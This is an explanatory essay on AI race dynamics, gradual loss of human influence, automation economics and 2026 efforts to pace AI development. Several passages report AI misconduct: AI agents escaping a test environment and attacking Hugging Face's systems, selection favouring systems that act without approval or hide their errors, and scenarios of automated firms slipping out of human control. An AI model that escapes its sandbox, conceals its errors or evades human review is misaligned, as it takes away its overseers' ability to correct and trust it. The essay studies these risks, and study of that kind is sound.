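A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety. When capabilities are public, even the strongest team may gamble, because it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team and e is the enmity between teams. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes less care. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving e cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

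Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages only illustrate how the factors interact. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race in which all teams are equally hostile and only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, precautions sometimes save time by exposing faults early, and a team in third place can do a lot of harm. The finding about knowledge applies only to knowledge of capabilities, so it gives no reason to conceal safety practices. An inspector who could vouch for a rival's precautions without revealing how advanced it was might calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent rivals from building trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that it makes public debate about the risks harder.

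*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on such races, in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate pay, but the participant's own risk built up, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also reflected early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. Players in a short game are a poor substitute for a company's board, which has lawyers and months to deliberate. But the players bore the risk themselves, whereas an AI company that causes a disaster passes much of the harm on to others, so it may be more tempted to choose unsafe development.

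### Production that continues whoever takes part

In these games, a participant who is scrupulous enough can hold out and accept the loss. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued that holding out may hardly affect the outcome. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021) describes processes that run in much the same way no matter which participants carry out each part. Wars and economies are his most familiar examples.

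Critch illustrated the idea with stories about a "production web". Companies automate their management because automated firms decide faster and cost less to run. These firms increasingly trade materials, machinery and electricity with one another, until they can make everything they need without outside suppliers. A company that slows down so people can follow its decisions loses business to a competitor. If a government closes one firm, another takes over its orders. Humanity eventually dies out in the stories, although no single person or machine caused it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explained that we can learn more about such failures from the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, than from the conduct of particular firms.

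Paul Christiano, whose own scenario of gradual loss of control relied on measurable targets, was not convinced that competition alone could produce this result. A firm whose machines faithfully served its shareholders would also be automated and efficient, so it is unclear when it would start using its resources against their interests. One possible answer is that each firm can serve its own shareholders well while the firms together use up something that none of them owns. Fishing fleets do this when every boat lands a good catch from a shrinking stock. But fishing nations sometimes agree on quotas, and shareholders who still controlled their firms could make similar agreements. The production web is most dangerous if the owners have already stopped understanding what their companies do.

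In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked which kinds of AI would multiply under competitive pressure. He revived Samuel Butler's comparison between machines and species and made it more exact. For natural selection to occur, individuals must vary, later generations must retain some of their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new versions out of old ones, and firms adopt some systems more widely than others.

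Suppose half the AI systems in an industry ask for approval before they act and half act alone. If firms use 20 per cent more of the systems that act alone each year, because they are quicker, and keep the number of the others constant, 86 per cent of the systems will act alone after ten years, even if no firm set out to reduce human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) calls traits "selfish" if they expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense, whatever the systems' goals. A system that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors would be selfish in this sense.

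The comparison with evolution is weak in several places. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, whereas developers design new versions of their systems on purpose. Customers, insurers and regulators then help determine which versions spread. Dog breeders used selection to make dogs tamer than wolves, and buyers could similarly favour controllable software by insisting on it. Inherited flaws are also easier to fix than in animals, because a developer can retrain a faulty system and replace every copy within days. And only a few companies build the most capable systems, so regulators have few to oversee.

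These differences matter less when buyers cannot see an important trait. A system that conceals its errors may sell better than one that reports them, just as a hospital that hides its waiting patients does better on its target. The differences would matter even less if AI systems designed and selected their own successors. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how much people continue to inspect and choose AI systems, which competition may reduce.

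### What firms gain and what governments gain

Firms drop human review mostly for commercial reasons. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each loan application, review adds $5 to each decision, or $5 million to a million decisions. Review also makes applicants wait, and some will go to a lender that answers in seconds. Investors add to the pressure when they pay for expected growth. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies with Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people and costing Boeing billions of dollars. A firm that thinks far enough ahead therefore has a commercial reason to keep some control, but managers whose pay depends on this year's results may not think that far ahead.

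Governments have other motives for handing decisions to software. In war, a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Since the 1980s, navies have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. Faster missiles give defenders less time and more reason to let software decide. Civil departments want to save money, as Australia's did when Robodebt replaced manual checks with automatic notices. A government may also want closer control of its population. In 1989, the East German secret police employed about 90,000 people full time to watch a country of some 16 million. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of that work with fewer staff, which would also make the government less dependent on its citizens' cooperation.

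These motives call for different remedies. A government can fine a firm, but no higher authority can punish two rival states, so each has to rely on inspection and the threat of retaliation. Customers can leave a lender more easily than citizens can leave a country. Yet governments have selfish reasons to keep people involved in decisions. Generals want weapons they can control, and a ruler has much to fear from a surveillance system that someone else controls.

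### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy an unconditional promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The news outlet Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, when capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more care as its lead grows. Anthropic's change also illustrates that a promise does little to bind a firm that can withdraw it without penalty.

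In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would make the need for coordination common knowledge. That would help most if each company would hold back once it was confident that the others would too, but it would change little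 if every company still gained by racing.

The same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and argued that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors so much that safety work could not keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators even if other companies did not.

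The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, resisted. President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down for fear of losing ground to China, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering.

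Some of the resistance concerned who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Brussels Times makes a similar point about countries. A slowdown limited to American companies would put them at a disadvantage, while one that also bound China would preserve the American lead. The lenders' game omits this problem because its two firms start as equals. When one side is ahead, an agreement that holds everyone to the same pace keeps the other side behind, so the side that is behind may refuse even if it takes the danger seriously.

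Competition law also makes it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat such an agreement as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. An American statute on joint research protects these agreements only partially. The companies therefore need the government either to grant a legal exemption or to impose a rule that makes an agreement unnecessary.

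The government chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, maintain an internal team that checks the controls, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of all this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no common method of testing, and because it is not a law, a company that breaks it currently risks little more than embarrassment. If penalties are introduced later, outside auditors could make them workable by detecting lapses that a regulator might otherwise miss.

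In September the United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that, according to the US treasury secretary, the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. An officer who approves a strike after looking at a screen for a few seconds could satisfy a principle this broad. On the same day, Trump told an economic summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). The two leaders could agree that neither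 wanted to lose command of his own weapons, but they did not agree to develop AI more slowly.

Anthropic then slowed its own work without waiting for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei set out principles for legislation and said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company had also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment, and had barred each new model from research on its successor for 14 days. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the lenders' game, in which a firm accepts a stricter rule for everyone than it would impose on itself alone.

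Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay. Not all competitors waited, and Google had released four new models since mid-October, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on the partisan website Freedom Bunker.

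Amodei thinks a company can also change its competitors' incentives by example. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In the lenders' game, a reputation that brought in better staff or more customers would have the same effect as a penalty for dropping review, and a benefit above 1 would be enough to make a firm keep it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI in order to have this influence, which leads others to race harder. Amodei acknowledges the tension, but believes the company's record justifies the strategy. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruitment, and it is weaker for practices that job candidates can't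 see.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want the law to go further. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Either a ban or a compulsory waiting period could carry penalties that outweigh the gain from racing, which no 2026 pledge did. But an American law would bind only the American side of the rivalry with China.

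### What arms control suggests

Rival states have sometimes limited an arms race without any authority above them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of five powers' battleship fleets. The limits held for more than a decade, partly because battleships are hard to hide. The navies competed in cruisers instead, which the treaty restricted less, and Japan left the system at the end of 1936. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons outright but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

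These cases suggest that rivals can sometimes cooperate, but they also show how much depends on inspection. Inspectors could count missiles, but checking whether people still control a company's software would require learning whether its reviewers have time to understand what they approve. That may take months inside the building. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this in companies that admit them, and he points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. China and the United States would find it much harder to accept each other's inspectors in their laboratories. Limits on the largest training runs would be easier to check, because those runs need big data centres and a lot of electricity.

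The parties to an arms treaty usually punish a violation by resuming the race. This deters cheating only if the other parties detect it before the violator gains a decisive lead. Missiles took years to build, while a leading AI company may be only a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. An agreement on AI would therefore need inspections frequent enough that nobody could gain much by cheating between them.

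## What happens when the economy, the state and culture no longer need people

A firm that hands decisions to software usually hands over the work as well, and a government that automates surveillance needs fewer police officers. Kulveit and colleagues ask how much influence people would keep if this happened almost everywhere. They argue that people get more influence from always having been needed to run factories, armies and tax offices than from voting or choosing what to buy. They think people overlook this influence because nobody has ever lived without it.

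### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues estimate that in the United States, pay for labour comes to about 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. The figures overlap because the first measures output as income and the second measures the same output as spending. Firms pay the workers they need, the workers spend their pay, and firms make what the workers want to buy. A coffee farmer grows coffee for strangers because they have money to buy it, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

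If machines could do nearly all work, most people would lose their pay, and firms would lose the reason to serve them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could also compete for the jobs people would move to. Employers must pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage when they hire people, but not when they use software. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which would make them easier to replace.

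The consumer spending figure supports the argument less well than the labour figure. It includes what wealthy owners spend, so it could stay at 70 per cent while firms switched from selling groceries to selling yachts. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine AI systems trading mostly with one another, as in Critch's production web, but that would require owners to lose control of their firms, a much larger assumption than mass unemployment.

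### The state

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this need did much to make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant them rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the forces assembled to stop them held back.

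AI could replace each of these ties. The government could tax AI companies instead of wages, use software to process claims and watch for unrest, and send autonomous weapons rather than conscripts to fight. It would then lose little revenue by neglecting schools and have less to fear from a protest. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a state might look well run, with less crime and less petty corruption, so its citizens might not notice how much influence they had lost.

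### Culture

An idea lasts only if people remember it and teach it to others, which limits how much it can harm them. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members do not have children, numbered several thousand in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and only a handful today. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideas could last longer if AI systems wrote, selected and spread them. AI systems could also try new versions of a conspiracy theory faster than people learn to resist it.

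Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, which sometimes took on a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and some of this text ended up in the training data of later AI models. The researchers report that models from other companies behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The character has done little harm, but it has persisted partly because models reproduce it so easily.

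The evidence is much thinner for culture than for the economy or the state. Books already preserve ideas that nobody believes, and an idea that circulates only among machines has little effect on people unless the machines act on it. People also cannot bargain with a culture as they can with an employer, so losing influence over it would not mean losing the power to strike.

### What a threat to stop work can win

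Suppose workers demand a concession, such as shorter hours, that would cost an economy's owners 10 per cent of its yearly output. If a strike would cost them 60 per cent, the owners do better to concede. If machines have taken over so much of the work that a strike would cost only 5 per cent, the owners do better to refuse. The workers could then win only a concession that costs the owners up to 5 per cent.

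The owners must also believe the threat. If they think the strike has probability p and would do damage d, they have reason to grant a concession costing c only if p × d is greater than c. A strike that would do damage of 60 but has only a one in ten chance of happening is an expected loss of 6, so it does not win a concession costing 10 either.

Bargaining power, the ability to win concessions because the other side would otherwise lose something, depends on being hard to replace, and income is a poor guide to it. A few hundred engineers who alone can restart a power grid may earn a tiny share of national income, but a strike by them could stop much of the economy. Millions of clerks who together earn a fifth of national income may have almost no bargaining power if software could do their work tomorrow at the same price. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy*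 (2011) that miners and railway workers helped win democratic rights because they could cut off a country's coal. Oil gave workers less power because it required fewer people and flowed through pipelines.

Workers can also overestimate how hard they are to replace. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government fired more than 11,000 of them and kept much of the traffic moving with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike.

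Some tasks may still need people for a long time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these "weak links". For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Until then, the people who do these tasks could keep considerable bargaining power, even if everyone else had lost theirs.

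Being needed gives people power only if they are free to withhold their work. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people, but they used violence to extract it instead of making concessions. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore applies best to societies where workers can organise, and it overstates how well economic need has protected people elsewhere.

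### Models of full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as machines learn to do more of the work. They divide work into small tasks and assume that machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. More of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another, much as a restaurant cannot replace washing-up with more cooking. With the values they choose, and as long as labour is scarce, output is

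Y = 0.5 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour, which they set at 1. The wage is what one extra unit of labour would add at the margin. Once machines can do everything, output is simply 0.5 × (K + L). The table shows what these formulas give.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
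|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 82% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 82% | 13.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 39% |
| 100% | 13.8 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7% |

If automation rises from 61 to 82 per cent of tasks while capital stays the same, output grows by almost a third but the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, because labour is no longer scarce. The 18 per cent of tasks that still need people use 18 per cent of the economy's 5.6 units of capital and labour, which is one unit, exactly the labour available. With any more automation, some workers would have to compete with machines for the same return. At 82 per cent automation, tripling the capital raises the wage to 2.4, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck again. But once machines can do every task, no amount of capital lifts the wage above 0.5.

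Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of it:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep pace.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If machines need only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
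- If rapid automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up.

They also found that wages could keep rising if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Scarce land or minerals would worsen the outlook for wages. The household in their model owns the capital as well as supplying the labour, so unlike a real worker with no savings, it grows richer even when wages collapse.

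Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. In his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep working alongside them. A person's wage then cannot exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If a computer could do an accountant's job for $40 an hour, nobody would pay the accountant $50. Wages stop rising while output keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

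Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AGI and working as before. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two studies use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all, and he assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker with no capital would earn 0.5, which is exactly what wages fall to after full automation. Wages are higher before the collapse because production with capital still requires workers.

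In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin relate Restrepo's argument to the idea that people, though much stronger than ants, could gain from trading with them because human time is valuable. The trade would give the ants little power. An employer who pays a worker exactly what the compute to replace them would cost loses nothing when the worker leaves. People could therefore earn good wages in Restrepo's economy and still have no bargaining power.

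People also supply savings, which firms borrow to invest. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when the owners of machines could fund further automation without workers' savings. Suppose output is 100 and continued automation needs investment of 25. If the owners earn 40 and save 40 per cent, they provide 16, and workers must provide the other 9. If the owners' income rises to 65, they save 26 and no longer need the workers' money. Edhan and Hellman call this "breakaway". Automation can bring breakaway closer even while reducing total output, if it shifts enough income to the owners. Near full automation, total labour income may shrink because fewer jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

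*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios, not forecasts, that run only to 2030. It comes from The Anthropic Institute, which is part of an AI company with an interest in the subject. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Labour's share of GDP falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If GDP without AI were 100, labour would earn about 59 instead of 60, and capital about 73 instead of 40. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, but wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could take away much of that gain.

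### What the data show so far

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that labour's share of US output fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. The size of the decline depends on the data and the starting year. In the longer series that Autor and Kausik analyse, the share fell by only about 0.1 per cent a year between 1954 and 2019. Not all of the decline comes from machines replacing workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who showed in 2015 that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs.

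Average wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If that share drops from 60 to 50 per cent while output per worker rises from 100 to 130, the average wage rises from 60 to 65. Autor and Kausik estimate that more automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. They attribute about 16 per cent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Their result assumes competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall if the share drops because firms have gained market power. They also warn that concentrated ownership of capital could endanger democracy even while wages rise.

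Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "relatively muted". The effects may stay small, or a much larger change may have only begun. Young workers may be affected first. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If firms stop hiring beginners, they will later have fewer experienced people who are hard to replace.

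### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy with states that depend on oil revenue. Such a state can pay its bills without an educated population, so it has less reason to educate its people. They expect governments that depend on taxes from AI companies to neglect their citizens in the same way, and suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

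In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He suggested that oil revenue weakens demands for a say in government by letting states keep taxes low and spending high, and that it also pays for security forces. People in oil states may also be slower to move into the industrial and service jobs where they would learn to organise.

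Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached a different conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Some of their results pointed the other way. Ross's comparison may partly reflect that badly governed countries have little to sell except oil. But Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, and that the harmful effect appears when the analysis focuses on later years. If they are right, a government's incentives depend on how much of the money it can collect. For AI, that would depend on where the companies are and how the government taxes them.

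Governments with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-ruling autocrats and similar oil and gas income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to buy their people's support. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would help people in an AI economy, because surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless.

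Legal status matters too. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, but they have few political rights. Citizens receive generous public services and jobs, although the economy could run with far less of their labour. This counts against the view that states look after the people whose work they need. Bargaining power explains the case better than labour alone, because individual migrants are easy to replace and the ruling family needs the citizens' loyalty.

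Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil because it does not run out and could also replace soldiers and officials. But many firms can build similar AI, whereas nobody can copy an oil field. If those firms compete, prices will fall and more of the benefit will go to their customers, leaving less profit to fund a government. The comparison with oil therefore works best if a few companies dominate the market.

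### Protection without work

Many people already live well without working. Shareholders collect dividends, and pensioners receive an income that governments rarely dare to cut because pensioners vote. Most constitutions also protect people whether or not they are useful. If these protections continued, people could lose their jobs without losing their influence.

Legal claims to income, such as pensions and dividends, need enforcement. A judge who orders the government to pay a pension relies on officials to obey, and a shareholder relies on courts and police to stop a company from keeping the dividend. If a small group commanded machines that did all this work, it could ignore a ruling without anyone else's cooperation. Pensioners are also an imperfect example of how people might fare in a society that no longer needs them, because they live among workers who pay for pensions and expect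 to need one.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership does not preserve power during rapid growth. Someone who owns 1 per cent of a country's capital will own only 0.1 per cent once others add nine times the existing amount. English landowners kept their estates during the Industrial Revolution but lost influence to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich, however, which counts somewhat against Kulveit and colleagues' more pessimistic scenarios. Property law often keeps protecting people after they lose power, partly because newer owners want the same protection.

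Engineers could build police robots to refuse unlawful commands, as human officers can. But citizens would need a way to check the robots' instructions, and they would have to secure it while officials still needed their cooperation.

### Shared ownership and public funds

If most income goes to the owners of machines, the obvious remedy is to make everyone an owner. Suppose output is 100 and wages fall from 60 to 10, with the rest going to owners of capital. A public fund that paid its returns to everyone would need to own about 56 per cent of all capital to replace the lost 50. If automation also tripled output to 300 and wages were still 10 per cent of it, they would be 30, and the fund would need to own only about 11 per cent of capital to keep people's total income at 60. People would be as well off as before, but their share of all income would fall from three-fifths to a fifth, and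 the remaining owners would have far more money to influence politics with.

Norway comes closest to this arrangement. It invests its oil revenue in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. Its government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. That is not enough to live on, so a fund that replaced wages would have to be several times larger, and building it would take decades of saving or a large transfer from existing owners.

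Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to a payment the legislature had not approved. The dividend survived because Alaskans valued it and could vote. A payment from AI profits would be just as vulnerable to cuts, and it would make people more dependent on the government that paid it.

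Giving people their own shares would leave less to the government's discretion. But when Russia distributed privatisation vouchers to its citizens in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from selling its shares to pay for an operation or a house.

Restrepo proposes either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Either would provide income to people whose work had lost its value, but neither would replace whatever else they got from working. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a universal income could fall behind its rivals. A tax on data centres would be easier to sustain if several countries charged it, because it would not put them at a disadvantage to one another.

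Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy its success with oil. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it discovered oil, so its citizens could insist on a share from the start. Likewise, workers who want a share of the profits from AI are in the best position to demand it while companies and governments still need their work.

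## How people who are formally in charge stop deciding

People can lose influence over decisions that are still their job to make. Suppose a bank installs software to assess loan applications but keeps its loan officers, who still sign every approval and answer for bad loans. Over a few years, they may go from weighing the software's advice to passing it on unexamined, although no manager tells them to stop deciding.

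### More cases and less time

Suppose one of the officers works eight hours a day and spends ten minutes on each application, so she handles 48 a day. At first she reads the file and forms her own view before looking at the software's recommendation. But the software makes applying easier, so the bank receives more applications, and its competitors' low costs discourage it from hiring more officers. At 240 applications a day, she has two minutes for each. At 2,400 she has twelve seconds, which is enough to read the recommendation but not the file.

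The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims by comparing each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests. Cigna called the reporting misleading and said that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. If the report is accurate, people can approve a machine's output unread even when the machine does something as simple as checking a list.

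A rise in the volume of work doesn't always make people stop deciding. At Anthropic, human review has become the slowest step in producing software as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If review is slowing the work, people must still be reviewing some of the code. The company can hire more reviewers, accept the delay or review less thoroughly.

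Many workers are moving into the loan officer's position. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied how more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. Where companies used it, workers did less of a task themselves and more supervising. Some customer service staff went from talking to customers to watching a bot do it. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) presented the study alongside Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment. But Armstrong and Shah were asking how AI could lead to better jobs, and they did not measure whether the supervisors still influenced outcomes. They found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, and they stress that employers have a lot of choice over this. Some supervisors check text all day, while others interpret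 and troubleshoot difficult cases. The evidence comes mainly from interviews at large companies in the early stages of adoption, so we can infer little from it about what happens after ten years of supervising.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Even a reviewer with enough time may follow a machine's advice without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it on the same events. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it.

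Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's bad advice. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

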